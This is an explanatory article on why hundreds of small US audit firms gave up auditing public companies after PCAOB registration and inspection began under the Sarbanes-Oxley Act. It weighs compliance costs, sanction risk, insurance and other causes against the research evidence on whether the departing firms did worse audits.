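# Why small audit firms left public company auditing after PCAOB inspection began, and whether audits improved

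## What changed for small audit firms when the PCAOB began registering and inspecting them?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of US public companies. Congress created it in the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* after a series of accounting scandals, ending nearly 25 years in which American audit firms had reviewed one another. From October 2003, a US firm had to register with the Board to audit public companies, which also made it subject to inspection. More than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies in the years that followed. Accounting researchers have since tried to determine which firms left, why they did, and whether audits improved after they left.

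### Audits and the firms that do them

An audit is an independent accounting firm's examination of a company's financial statements. Management prepares the accounts, and the auditor tests some of the figures against evidence such as bank confirmations, contracts and a count of warehouse stock. The auditor then signs an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's position fairly, or states that it cannot give one. A company that files annual accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, must include such an opinion. These companies are called "issuers" in the Act.

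Issuers, rather than the investors and lenders who rely on audit opinions, hire and pay the auditors. Auditors therefore have some reason to go easy on the issuers they audit, and most arguments for supervising auditors start from this conflict of interest.

Audit firms differ greatly in size. According to the PCAOB's *Proposed Amendments to Periodic Inspection Requirements*, a Board member's statement of May 2007, 829 registered firms had issued an audit report in the previous two years, but only ten had issued reports for more than 100 SEC clients in the last year. Four firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, the "Big Four") audited nearly 99 percent of the revenues of all SEC reporting companies.

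The remaining one percent still includes many companies. The PCAOB's *Information for Small Firms* defines a smaller firm as one that works on the audits of 100 or fewer public companies. It reports more than 500 such firms, with over 3,200 public companies as clients. A newly listed business with a dozen staff has little use for a global firm and probably little money to pay for one, so it often keeps the local accountant it started with. The PCAOB's *Smaller Accounting Firms' Vital Role of Protecting Investors*, a Board member's 2025 speech, lists Boeing, Coca-Cola, Bank of America and Kroger as companies that used small local auditors before growing.

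### Peer review before 2002

Auditors had regulated themselves since the 1970s, when an earlier set of scandals led to congressional hearings. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's national association, responded by setting up a section for firms with SEC clients. Firms in the section had to undergo a peer review every three years. According to *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010), the firm under review chose its own reviewer, typically another audit firm. The reviewer read manuals and checklists, interviewed staff, looked through the working papers of some audits, and issued one of three opinions.

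An unmodified opinion was a pass, but it could still list weaknesses if the reviewer saw more than a remote possibility that the firm had broken auditing standards and had no evidence that it actually had. Such evidence called for a modified opinion, or an adverse one in egregious cases. Reviewers seldom gave either. In Lennox and Pittman's sample, 255 of the 267 reports that listed exactly two weaknesses were unmodified.

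A bad result also had few consequences. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, note that the profession funded the programme, designed it to be non-punitive and rarely imposed a penalty even after reviewers' findings could lead to one. Reviewers also tended to work from the audit firm's head office and concentrate on firm-wide matters such as hiring and accepting clients.

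Clients evidently thought the reviews carried information. Lennox and Pittman cite earlier work by Hilary and Lennox, who found that firms gained clients in the year after a clean review and lost them after an unfavourable one. Lennox and Pittman also found that a firm was more likely to change its reviewer after a modified or adverse opinion. Because firms lost clients after a bad review, they had good reason to look for a more lenient reviewer, and the system let them do so.

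The collapse of Enron, an energy trading company that had hidden large debts, ended peer review. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms in the world. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean peer review in December 2001, shortly before Andersen admitted to shredding documents from the Enron audit. Small firms had no part in this, but Congress applied its remedy to every firm with a public company client, including sole practitioners with only one.

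### Registration

The new Board is a private non-profit corporation with five full-time members, exactly two of whom must be or have been certified public accountants. The SEC appoints the members, approves the Board's rules and can overturn its penalties. A levy on public companies provides most of the Board's funding, so it does not depend financially on the firms it inspects.

Under section 102 of the Act, an unregistered firm commits an unlawful act if it prepares or issues an audit report on an issuer, or takes part in preparing one. To register, a firm completed Form 1, which the Board explained part by part in the Federal Register (2003). An applicant had to supply:

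- the names of the issuers it had audited in the previous and current calendar years, with the fees it had billed each of them for audit, other accounting and non-audit work, and the names of those it expected to audit;
- a summary of its quality control policies, the procedures by which a firm supervises its audits and keeps its staff independent of clients;
- details of pending criminal cases against the firm or its people, of pending civil and disciplinary cases over their audit work, and of certain cases from the previous five years that had gone against them;
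- copies of any recent SEC filing in which a client had disclosed an accounting disagreement with the firm;
- the name and licence numbers of every accountant who had spent at least ten hours on issuer audits in the last calendar year;
- a consent to give testimony and documents when the Board requested them, and an undertaking to get the same consent from the firm's people as a condition of their employment.

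The consent had the broadest reach because it covered requests that the Board had not yet made, and Congress made continued compliance a condition of staying registered. Most of the application form became public once the Board had decided on the application. A firm could ask the Board to withhold proprietary information, but the Board expected to grant such requests for the quality control summary only in unusual circumstances.

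Small firms paid little to register, so the fee is very unlikely to have deterred them. Under the scale that the PCAOB set in July 2003, a firm with 1 to 49 issuer clients paid $500 and a firm with 50 to 100 paid $3,000, while a firm with more than a thousand paid $390,000.

The deadline for US firms to register with the PCAOB was 22 October 2003. The Board had 45 days to consider each application, so it warned that firms applying after the first week of September might miss the deadline. By 22 October it had approved 598 firms, according to Accounting Today's *Board approves registration of 598 accounting firms* (2003).

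The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rules Relating to Registration System* (2003) summarises sixteen comment letters. Some came from foreign governments and professional bodies, and several of these raised concerns about the burden on small firms and the risk of further consolidation. The others came from the six largest US firms, the accountants' institute and the association of state accountancy boards, and no small American audit firm wrote in its own name.

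### Inspection

Section 104 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the PCAOB to inspect a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 issuers, and at least every three years if it regularly audits 100 or fewer. Under the Board's rules, which appear in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule and Form Relating to Inspections* (2004), a single audit report on one issuer in any of the three previous calendar years was enough to bring a firm into the three-year cycle.

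Small firms were inspected as often as they had been peer reviewed, but who reviewed them and what the reviewers could look at changed. Inspectors were the Board's employees, and the Board did not expect practising accountants to take part. Some critics objected, including Palmrose, whom Lennox and Pittman quote as arguing that the Board had given up current expertise to appear independent. The Board, however, said its inspectors had an average of 12 years' experience in public practice.

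Inspectors, not the firm, choose which audits to review. The Act directs them to review selected engagements from various offices and staff, and allows them to pick audits that are already the subject of a lawsuit. They must also evaluate the firm's quality control system. The firm has to provide records and answer questions, and the Board has explained that this duty extends beyond the papers from issuer audits. A firm with forty private clients and one public client could not limit inspectors to the public client's file. Peer review of private-company work also continued, so such a firm could face both peer review and PCAOB inspection.

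The PCAOB's *Inspection Procedures* states that an inspection is not designed to cover all of a firm's audits or "to identify every deficiency in the reviewed audits". A clean report is therefore fairly weak evidence of good work, particularly for a firm with many clients. Lennox and Pittman found that in the first round the Board used old peer review reports to pick out weaker firms to inspect first, so the earliest results do not come from a random sample of small auditors.

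A firm could avoid a regular inspection by giving up its public clients and requesting to withdraw from registration, if the Board allowed it. Starting on the fifth day after the firm filed a completed withdrawal request, the Board could forgo a regular inspection that had not yet begun.

### What the public sees

After the fieldwork, the firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to reply. The Board attaches the reply, with confidential material removed, to the final report and sends both to the SEC and the state authorities that license the firm.

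Part I of the public inspection report describes serious failures in particular audits, without naming the clients. Part II criticizes the firm's quality control, and section 104 keeps these criticisms secret if the firm fixes the problems to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. If the firm does nothing, the Board publishes them after that deadline. If the firm tries to fix the problems but the Board remains unsatisfied, the firm may appeal to the SEC, and the Board publishes the criticisms 30 days after the appeal unless the SEC orders otherwise. The threat of publication seems to have worked on the largest firms. Gipper and colleagues report that all of the Big Four received quality control criticisms in their first inspections and avoided publication by making changes.

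For someone choosing an auditor, a PCAOB inspection report is in some ways less useful than a peer review, because it gives no overall grade and usually omits quality control problems. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 PCAOB reports, 250 of which disclosed no weaknesses, and found that the number of weaknesses did not predict whether a firm later gained or lost market share. They concluded that the public knew less about audit firm quality than before PCAOB inspections began. However, their test measured how clients responded to the reports, and an inspection could still improve a firm's audits through the private part of the process, which clients don't see.

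### Sanctions

After a bad inspection, the Board may refer its findings to the SEC or a state authority, or open its own investigation. It can impose a sanction only after bringing specific charges and hearing a defence. The hearings are normally private. An appeal to the SEC suspends the sanction until the SEC decides otherwise.

Under the Act as it stood in 2002, the Board could fine an individual up to $100,000 and a firm up to $2 million for an ordinary violation, and could also censure them or require training. The maximum fines were $750,000 and $15 million for intentional, knowing or reckless conduct, or repeated negligence. Such conduct was also required before the Board could end a small practice by suspending or revoking its registration or barring its people from working for any registered firm. A firm could also lose its registration for refusing to cooperate with an investigation.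 The Board used these powers sparingly. Gipper and colleagues count 131 sanctions from 2003 through 2012, arising from 56 separate violations.

### From the Act to the first triennial inspections

The Board built the system in stages, starting with the largest firms. Inspectors made limited visits to the Big Four, which had volunteered, before the SEC gave final approval to the inspection rules in its *Order Approving Proposed Rules Relating to Inspections of Registered Public Accounting Firms* (2004).

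| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2002 | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act becomes law |
| January 2003 | The PCAOB begins operations |
| 25 April 2003 | The SEC finds the Board ready, which starts a 180-day clock for registration |
| June 2003 | Limited inspections of the Big Four begin |
| 16 July 2003 | The SEC approves the registration rules |
| 7 October 2003 | The Board adopts its inspection rules |
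| 22 October 2003 | Registration deadline for US firms |
| 2004 | Full annual inspections of large firms and the first triennial inspections of small US firms begin |
| 19 April 2004 | Registration deadline for non-US firms |
| 1 June 2004 | The SEC approves the inspection rules |
| 26 August 2004 | The Board issues its first reports, on the Big Four |
| End of 2006 | Original limit for the first inspection of a small firm that registered in 2003 |

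The Board later relaxed that last deadline. Hundreds of small firms had registered at nearly the same time, and the PCAOB's *Retention of Rule 4003(d) Relating to Inspection Frequency* explains that the Board would have faced a surge of work every third year without some freedom to move their first and second inspections. By May 2007 inspectors had finished fieldwork at roughly 600 firms, while more than 1,000 were subject to periodic inspection. A small firm could therefore be registered and expecting an inspection for three years or more before the first one took place.

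### How researchers measure audit quality

Researchers can't directly observe whether an audit was good, so they rely on indirect measures such as restatements. A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published, and it suggests that the auditor missed something. Hermanson and colleagues, whose work Lennox and Pittman summarise, found that 22 of 316 early inspection reports on small firms disclosed a restatement resulting from the inspection.

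A going-concern opinion is an auditor's warning of substantial doubt that the client will survive the next year. Clients dislike these opinions, so researchers often treat an auditor's willingness to issue one to a failing company as a sign of independence. Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that a statistical model attributes to management's accounting choices rather than to the company's ordinary business. Large discretionary accruals may mean that the auditor let management shape the reported profit, or that the model fits the company badly.

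An audit deficiency, finally, is an inspector's finding that the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion it signed. It is the most direct measure of the audit itself, because the inspector has read the working papers. But only inspected firms can have deficiencies on record, so a firm that gave up its public clients before its first inspection has no record to compare with other firms'.

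## Why would registration and inspection make a small firm leave?

No rule forced a small audit firm to give up its public clients in 2003. The partners could register, wait for the inspectors and carry on, so an explanation of the exits has to start from what they stood to gain and lose by staying. Put as a formula, a firm stays if

**(number of issuer clients × margin per client) − fixed compliance cost − (chance of a sanction × cost of a sanction) ≥ 0**

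Each term is an annual amount, with one-off costs such as the registration form spread over several years. When the total is negative, the partners are better off keeping only their private clients.

### The terms

The margin is what remains of an audit fee after the firm has paid for the work. Grassi & Co., a Long Island firm, gave up 40 public clients worth about $1.5 million in audit fees, or about $37,500 per client, according to *Small Accounting Firms Exit Auditing*, a press report from late August 2003. A February 2003 article in the Journal of Accountancy put small firms' predicted profit on traditional services at 26.8 cents per dollar, which would make the margin about $10,000 per client. This estimate is probably high, because only the profit beyond what the same staff could earn on other work should count. The Act also reduced the margin by barring auditors from selling eight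 kinds of nonaudit service, including bookkeeping, to the public companies they audited.

Fixed compliance cost is what a firm must spend to audit public companies at all, whether it has one public client or fifty. The $500 registration fee was a trivial part of it. *Small Accounting Firms Exit Auditing* describes how a longtime partner at Aronson & Co. in Rockville, Maryland, spent more than 100 hours preparing the registration form. The firm also hired an outside lawyer for the questions about its accountants' criminal convictions, because it worried that asking employees in the wrong way might break employment law. Aronson had about 12 public clients, so the form took roughly eight partner hours for each. A firm with one client would have had to cover the cost of all 100 hours from a single audit fee.

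Other fixed costs recur. In July 2003 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that 37 states required their own peer reviews, and that nobody yet knew whether a PCAOB inspection would meet those requirements. Some firms told GAO that a double review might push smaller practices out of public company work. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Accounting and Small Business* (2003) raised a similar worry about an SEC proposal to make audit partners hand over their public clients every five years, because a firm with only one partner qualified for such work would have nobody to take them over.

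A firm's chance of being sanctioned depends on how good its audits are and how strict the inspectors are. No small firm had been through a PCAOB inspection in 2003, so partners had to guess how strict inspectors would be. That September, the chairman of the PCAOB told a Senate committee that inspectors would look at matters peer reviewers had traditionally left alone, such as which behaviour a firm rewarded when it paid and promoted its partners. Sanctions then turned out to be rare. Gipper and colleagues counted an average of fewer than six violations a year. Partners who left for fear of a sanction may therefore have overestimated the danger. But sanctions would also have been rare if the firms most at risk had already left, and the low count is consistent with both explanations.

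A sanction costs a small firm much more than the fine. Such a firm usually earns most of its income from private clients and tax work. A public disciplinary case can damage all of that business, and the firm takes this risk only for the fees from its few public clients. "People just didn't want to risk their entire career for one bad audit," Louis Grassi, the managing partner of one firm, told the press. Even without a sanction, a bad inspection report can be costly, because the smallest firms typically lose their public clients after one, according to research by Brian Daugherty reported in Compliance Week.

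### A worked example

The figures below are invented. Each client brings the firm a margin of $10,000, compliance costs a fixed $25,000, and a sanction would cost the firm $800,000. A careful firm has a 3 percent chance of a sanction, and a careless firm has a 30 percent chance.

| Firm | Total margin | Fixed cost | Expected cost of sanctions | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, 2 clients | $20,000 | $25,000 | $24,000 | −$29,000 | Leaves |
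| Careful, 20 clients | $200,000 | $25,000 | $24,000 | +$151,000 | Stays |
| Careless, 20 clients | $200,000 | $25,000 | $240,000 | −$65,000 | Leaves |
| Careless, 30 clients | $300,000 | $25,000 | $240,000 | +$35,000 | Stays |

The careful firm with two clients leaves even if its partners are certain that an inspector would find nothing wrong, because its $20,000 margin does not cover the $25,000 fixed cost. The two firms with 20 clients differ only in sanction risk, so that risk determines whether each one leaves.

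The last row is less encouraging for a regulator, because a careless firm with enough clients stays in the market. With these numbers, a careful firm needs five clients to stay and a careless one needs 27. The example somewhat understates the careless firm's risk, because it holds the chance of a sanction constant as the firm adds clients, even though each extra audit gives inspectors another file to choose from.

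It also leaves out the possibility that a careless firm improves, which is presumably what the Board hoped for. Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, model an auditor who chooses high or low effort each period. High effort costs more but makes a deficiency less likely. The chance that inspectors report a deficiency is the chance that one exists multiplied by the chance that they detect and report it, and the auditor controls only the first. Inspectors also look harder at a firm with a recent deficiency, so low effort this year raises the firm's expected costs in later years too.

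Auditors in Liu and Matsuno's model cannot leave the market, but their idea also applies to the example. The careless firm with 20 clients could become careful and earn $151,000 a year, or $7,550 per client, before the cost of improving. It should improve if that costs less than $151,000 a year and leave if it costs more. On this reasoning, inspection drives out weak firms that cannot improve cheaply, while the others improve and stay.

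### Exit by size or exit by quality

Firms can therefore leave because they are small, because their audits are poor, or for both reasons, and the public benefits only to the extent that poor audits are a cause. If fixed costs drove firms out, the new regime removed those with one or two public clients regardless of how good their audits were, and their clients had fewer auditors to choose from with no clear benefit in return. The risk of sanctions would instead have disproportionately driven out firms whose audits an inspector would have faulted.

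The firms that left could be worse auditors on average than those that stayed even if quality influenced nobody's decision. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that 40 percent of firms with one or two public clients do poor audits, against 20 percent of firms with more. If all the firms with one or two clients leave, whatever their quality, and all the others stay, the leavers are twice as likely to be poor auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that the more than six hundred small firms that left were worse auditors than those that stayed. This is evidence that quality affected who left only to the extent that the comparison holds the number of clients fixed.

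To separate the effects of fixed cost and sanction risk, a researcher needs to know at least how many issuers each firm audited before the Act and how good its audits were, by a measure that predates the Act. If fixed cost was the only reason to leave, leavers and stayers with two clients each should have equally good records. If sanction risk was the only reason, firms with equally good records should have left at about the same rate whether they had two clients or twenty. The PCAOB's registration forms are little help because a firm that left before registering never filed one.

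Even with such data, the two explanations overlap a little, because weaker firms may have faced higher fixed costs. A firm that had never written down its quality control policies had to do so before it could complete the registration form.

The date a firm left also helps explain why it left. A firm that registered in 2003 and gave up its public clients after its first inspection had already paid to register, so registration cost is a poor explanation for its leaving. Exits before the registration deadline are harder to interpret. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Warns* (2003) reported that in July 2003 the Board proposed that a firm under investigation or facing disciplinary proceedings should not be free to withdraw its registration. This gave a firm with bad audits a reason to leave before it registered, but a good firm with only one public client might also have left then to avoid the paperwork.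 Many firms did delay registering. In August 2003 the Board's staff contacted about 500 firms that were known to audit public companies and had not yet sought access to the registration system.

### What the partners said

Read, Rama and Raghunandan (2004), in *Local and regional audit firms and the market for SEC audits*, examined all auditor resignations from 2000 to 2003. They found 47 local and regional firms that resigned in 2002 and 2003 and were reported in a client's SEC filing to be giving up all SEC audits, compared with only eight in the previous two years. In interviews, partners of these firms gave three main reasons: they expected stricter PCAOB oversight, their liability insurance cost more, and companies registered with the SEC were under closer scrutiny.

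The jump from eight to 47 is good evidence that something changed in 2002, although it covers only a small part of the exits. The interviews are weaker evidence about motive. "Stricter oversight" could mean tiresome paperwork or fear of what an inspector would find, and a partner who was afraid had good reason to blame the paperwork.

Grassi had 40 clients, so fixed cost is an unlikely reason for its exit. Its managing partner pointed to risk, but Accounting Today's *Grassi SEC Client Defects to Marcum & Kliegman* (2003) had reported in May that five Grassi partners had left for a nearby rival, taking about $8 million in audit business. The rival's managing partner, who was not a neutral source, said that Grassi no longer had the expertise for SEC work. Grassi replied that the figure was $2 million too high and that most of the departed clients were "on life support". A firm that has just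 lost its specialists may well leave the market whatever the regulator does.

Two other firms in the press report had about a dozen public clients each and made opposite choices. Good Swartz, in Los Angeles, gave its clients up, and one of its partners described them as tiny companies short of cash whose added risk was not worth the trouble. Aronson stayed, and its managing partner said that public audits maintained the firm's technical skills, helped it recruit and kept the respect of its government contracting and real estate clients. The formula leaves out these benefits. It also cannot explain why many small firms with no SEC clients registered, as Read and colleagues found. Partners of those firms mostly said that they wanted to signal the quality of their work to private companies and nonprofits. A fuller formula would include the value of registration for the rest of the practice,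 which is presumably higher for a firm that expects to pass its inspection.

Far fewer firms left than forecasters at the time expected. Allan Koltin, a consultant to accounting firms, predicted in the same press report that the number of firms auditing public companies would fall from 850 to fewer than 100 within two years. By 20 May 2004, 859 firms had registered and almost 200 applications were pending, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Beyond the First Year* (2004), and the great majority of the registered firms audited fewer than ten companies. Some had no public clients, so the count overstates the number of active auditors, but Koltin's prediction was still far too low. One likely reason is that staying becomes more profitable as other firms leave. Marcum & Kliegman, Grassi's rival, picked up more than 40 public clients from departing firms in about a year, which let it spread its fixed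 costs over more audits. The remaining auditors can probably also charge more because they have fewer competitors.

### Other causes in the same years

Registration, inspection and several other changes all reached every US firm with public clients at about the same time. In a white paper summarised in USC Marshall's *Marshall Faculty Publications, Awards, and Honors* (2026), Clive Lennox, who co-wrote the 2011 study of the exits, argues that audit regulation is generally weak in this respect, because a rule imposed on the whole market at once leaves no comparison group. Researchers therefore have to weigh the rival causes by their timing and by the kind of firm each would have driven out.

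Of the possible causes of exit, Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 is the easiest to dismiss, because it created work for small firms. The remaining large firms took on many of Andersen's clients and dropped smaller ones. Journal of Accountancy's *Practice Management* (2007) quotes the PCAOB's chairman as saying that the Big Four had lost more than 1,000 public clients since Andersen's collapse, while firms outside the largest eight had gained more than 580. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006) found that small firms as a group gained 349 more clients than they lost in 2003 and 2004. Hundreds of firms were therefore leaving while work was available, though much of it was risky. Among companies with a going-concern opinion that left a large auditor, 92 percent went to a mid-sized or small one, compared with about 69 percent of all companies that left large auditors. A careful firm might reasonably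 have turned such clients away, but that does not explain why weak firms in particular would leave.

Some small companies left the public market, so their auditors lost public clients. GAO counted 143 companies that went private in 2001 and 245 in 2004, with the sharpest rise in 2003. The 2004 figure is about 2 percent of all public companies. An auditor with only one public client stops auditing public companies when that client goes private. But even if each of the hundred or so extra departures a year had been its auditor's last public client, they would explain only a fraction of more than 600 exits. These exits would also fall mostly on the smallest auditors, regardless of quality, since an auditor with one client is the most exposed. GAO adds that some small firms merged with others, which reduced the number of firms without any auditor giving up public work.

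Section 404 of the Act, the provision companies complained about most, came too late to explain most of the exits. It requires management to report on the company's internal controls, the checks that keep error and fraud out of the accounts, and requires the auditor to give an opinion on them. Companies with more than $75 million of publicly held shares had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004, over a year after the registration deadline. The SEC repeatedly postponed the date for smaller companies, and as of September 2005 they had until July 2007. Companies below the threshold were later exempted from the auditor's opinion, the subject of *SOX 404(b) exemption effects on auditor changes* (2016). In GAO's data, only 66 of 2,263 companies worth $75 million or less had implemented section 404 by August 2005. Companies that moved from one small auditor to another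 in 2003 and 2004 had an average market value of about $18 million, so the typical client of a small firm was well below the threshold.

Some partners may have left in anticipation of section 404, and from 2004 it probably had an indirect effect. Duguay, Minnis and Sutherland (2019), in *Regulatory Spillovers in Common Audit Markets*, describe section 404 as a surge in demand for accountants' time, strong enough to raise audit fees at nonprofits. Better-paid work elsewhere makes a small public client less attractive to good auditors at least as much as to weak ones. Duguay and colleagues distinguish this surge from the creation of the PCAOB, whose separate standards and inspections made it more expensive for one firm to serve both public and private clients. Firms could avoid that expense by specialising, and those that kept only private clients would be leaving public company auditing because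 of a fixed cost.

Insurance and litigation are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. They were already a burden before the registration deadline, and GAO found in 2003 that 38 of the 46 firms answering its survey reported a great or moderate upward effect on their costs. Some smaller firms told GAO that they had limited their practices to nonpublic clients or were considering it. Only one insurer would cover Aronson's whole practice, and three others wanted to exclude its SEC clients. An insurance broker told the press that rates had often doubled for audit firms that could get cover.

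Whether insurance drove out weak auditors in particular depends on how insurers set their terms. An insurer that refuses all SEC work, or charges every firm the same extra premium for it, adds to the fixed cost and so pushes out firms with few clients. An insurer that looks at a firm's record charges careless auditors more, and they also have more reason to fear a lawsuit. In the formula, the expected cost of a lawsuit, like that of a sanction, is its probability multiplied by a large cost, and both expected costs are higher for firms that do poor work. Evidence that the firms that left were worse auditors than firms of the same size that stayed would therefore count against Andersen's collapse, companies going private and section 404 as the main explanation. It would not by itself show whether the firms feared inspection or lawsuits.

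## How many small firms left, and were they worse auditors than those that stayed?

The argument that the exits were good for investors rests mostly on a 2011 study by DeFond and Lennox. They counted the small auditors that stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, compared their records with those of the firms that stayed, and looked at the opinions their former clients received from new auditors. They concluded that the departing firms were worse auditors, and that PCAOB inspection had improved audit quality by giving such firms a reason to leave.

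The evidence is fairly good on how many small firms left and how their audits compared with those of the firms that stayed. It is weaker for the claim that inspection caused the departures, mainly because many of the firms left before an inspector could have visited them.

### More than six hundred exits

DeFond and Lennox found that over 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients left the market for public company audits after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A firm leaves this market when it stops auditing companies that file with the SEC, even if it keeps its private clients and stays registered with the PCAOB for years.

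DeFond and Lennox's study covers 2001 to 2008, according to *Literature Review of the PCAOB* (Lillywhite, Lyu and Zamani, 2017). The departures seem to have clustered near the start of that period. *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation on the Exit of Small* (Fargher, Jiang and Yu, 2018), which re-examined the question, dates the exits that DeFond and Lennox found to 2002 through 2004, when the Act was passed, the registration deadline fell and the first inspections of small firms took place. Lillywhite and colleagues also cite a count, from an earlier version of the Fargher paper, of 618 small firms that left between the Act and the end of 2008. That total includes firms that left late in the period, so it doesn't show how many left early.

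The 600 firms that left and the 829 registered firms that issued audit reports in the two years to May 2007 add up to about 1,400, so roughly two in five had left. The share of the original American firms that left was probably higher, because the 829 include newcomers and, presumably, foreign firms. *The Quality of Audit Firms Entering the Public Company Audit Market* (Kitto, Lamoreaux and Williams) counts 388 firms that entered between 2004 and 2017 with no earlier experience of public company audits. The number of active auditors therefore fell by less than the number of exits.

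The firms that left came from a population of very small practices. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) used peer reviews of 1,001 audit firms from 1997 to 2003. The median firm employed 25 people and had one SEC client. Since 32 percent of firms had none, at least a quarter of the firms with any SEC client had exactly one. The mean was almost 13 clients, but only because the sample included very large firms, one with 2,975. The small firms' clients also appear to have been small, since GAO's average for companies that moved between small auditors was about $18 million.

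### Why other counts are so much lower

Read and colleagues found only 47 local and regional firms that gave up SEC audits in 2002 and 2003, less than a tenth of DeFond and Lennox's total. DeFond and Lennox's later study covers more years, but the main difference is what each team counted.

Read and colleagues counted an auditor only if it resigned and a client's SEC filing disclosed that the auditor was giving up all SEC work. This excludes firms whose only public client dismissed them, went bankrupt or sold itself to a larger company, and firms whose client reported the resignation but didn't mention the auditor's wider plans. DeFond and Lennox counted all firms that were no longer in the market, for whatever reason. So 47 is roughly the minimum number of deliberate withdrawals in those two years, and 600 is roughly the maximum for the whole period.

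Mergers account for part of the gap. If a two-partner firm joins a larger one, its name disappears from audit opinions, although the same partners may go on auditing the same client. Unless a researcher traces the merger, the smaller firm appears to have exited. According to Lillywhite and colleagues, Christensen and Smith (2016) found significant rates of merger among small audit firms after the Act, along with acquisitions of small firms by larger ones.

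The PCAOB's register is a poor guide to how many firms left. It misses almost all of the first wave, because firms that quit before the October 2003 deadline had no reason to register. It also grew while hundreds of auditors were leaving the market, as firms with no public clients joined. Lillywhite and colleagues report 735 registered US firms in 2003 and 1,208 at the end of 2015. More than 400 of the additions came in around 2009, when the SEC began to require registered auditors for securities brokers and dealers. Between 2004 and 2015 inspectors visited an average of only 15 percent of registered US firms a year, although a three-year cycle would imply about a third if every firm had an issuer client. Lillywhite and colleagues suggest that turnover and firms without relevant clients explain the shortfall, but they could not verify this.

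Firms also leave public company auditing through ordinary client turnover, particularly firms with a single client. In the year after their peer reviews, the firms in Hilary and Lennox's sample lost 749 SEC clients through dismissals, or about 6 percent of their SEC clients. Small firms probably lost clients faster. Bourveau, Fluharty-Jaidee and colleagues, in *The Landscape of Auditing in U.S. Capital Markets*, found that switching declined between 2003 and 2023 among clients of the largest firms but stayed high among clients of smaller ones.

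As a rough calculation, suppose that 6 to 12 percent of single-client auditors lose that client each year, and that between a quarter and a half of the 1,400 firms had only one client. Dismissals alone would then leave 20 to 85 firms a year without a client, though some would find another. That is at most 250 firms from 2002 to 2004, well short of six hundred, but over the seven years to 2008 the upper estimate reaches nearly six hundred. The evidence that something unusual happened therefore depends on whether the exits were concentrated in the early years. Read and colleagues' count is small but very useful here, because they found only eight withdrawals in 2000 and 2001 using the same method.

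### The comparison of leavers and stayers

DeFond and Lennox compared firms that left with firms that stayed on most of their measures of audit quality. For the measure based on going-concern opinions, they compared the departing auditor with its successor.

| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance of peer review | Leavers and stayers | Leavers avoided it more |
| Failure to comply with PCAOB rules | Leavers and stayers | Leavers failed more |
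| Severity of peer review reports | Leavers and stayers | Leavers had worse reports |
| Severity of PCAOB inspection reports | Inspected leavers and stayers | Leavers had worse reports |
| Going-concern opinions | Successor auditors and leavers | Successors were more likely to issue them |

These measures all support the same conclusion, and together they are more persuasive than any one alone. But they differ a good deal in how closely they track audit quality.

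Before 2002, the accountants' institute required its members to undergo peer review, but a firm outside the institute could audit a public company without it, and quite a few probably did. Hilary and Lennox found both a peer review and an annual report on file for only about 680 firms with SEC clients, compared with the roughly 1,400 firms estimated above. The difference is large, though missing paperwork and foreign firms must explain some of it.

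Avoiding peer review may partly reflect a firm's size, because a firm with one public client might have decided that a review cost too much. There is some evidence that it reflects audit quality as well. Löhlein (2016), in *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*, reviewed 47 studies of the two systems, several of which compared firms that took part in peer review with firms that did not. Rollins and Bremser found that the SEC was less likely to sanction reviewed firms. Krishnan and Schauer found that reviewed firms' clients complied better with accounting rules, although O'Keefe and colleagues found no significant relationship of this kind. These studies can't easily show that peer review improved firms, because good firms may have been keener to join. But DeFond and Lennox's measure only requires that firms avoiding review tended to do worse audits, whatever the reason.

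Failure to comply with PCAOB rules is a weaker measure of audit quality than avoidance of peer review. In 2003 the easiest rule for a small firm to break was presumably the duty to register, and a partner who had already decided to leave had little reason to register. Non-compliance may therefore result from the decision to leave rather than indicate the poor quality that led to it. Peer review avoidance has less of this problem, at least where the firm had avoided review before anyone knew there would be a PCAOB.

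Peer reviewers rarely used the bottom grades, so a comparison of their severity has to rely heavily on the number of weaknesses they listed. In Lennox and Pittman's data, 1,018 reports listed none. The weaknesses ranged widely. Hilary and Lennox quote an unmodified report that listed missing disclosures on matters such as credit risk, and an adverse one in which "five of six audits reviewed were substandard".

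The evidence is mixed on whether peer review reports reflected the quality of audits. Casterella and colleagues used the records of a company that insured audit firms against liability. According to Lennox and Pittman and to Löhlein, they found that firms with unfavourable reviews tended to have overworked staff and risky clients, and that the number of weaknesses in a review was associated with malpractice claims. Gunny and Zhang found no significant link between peer review reports and the quality of clients' reported earnings. Reviewers did not directly test whether the audit work was right, so a firm with tidy files could hide a lot of poor work.

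Some known faults of peer review would have made the leavers look better than they were. Anantharaman, whose work Löhlein covers, found that firms that picked their own reviewers got more favourable reports than firms whose reviewers the institute appointed. If weak firms chose lenient reviewers more often than good firms did, the true gap between leavers and stayers was wider than the peer reviews suggest. Later reports may also understate the gap, because the firms with the worst reviews tended to abandon peer review once PCAOB inspections began, as Lennox and Pittman found.

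**The severity of inspections.** Inspection reports reflect audit work more directly than peer reviews do. Hermanson and colleagues found that 80 percent of the defects in audit work in the 316 early reports they studied came from insufficient substantive testing. In this testing, the accountant checks the figures themselves, for instance by asking customers to confirm what they owe. A firm that skips it has little basis for its opinion. Gunny and Zhang found that clients had lower-quality earnings where inspectors had reported breaches of accounting rules. This gives inspection severity some outside support as a measure of audit quality, which peer review severity lacks.

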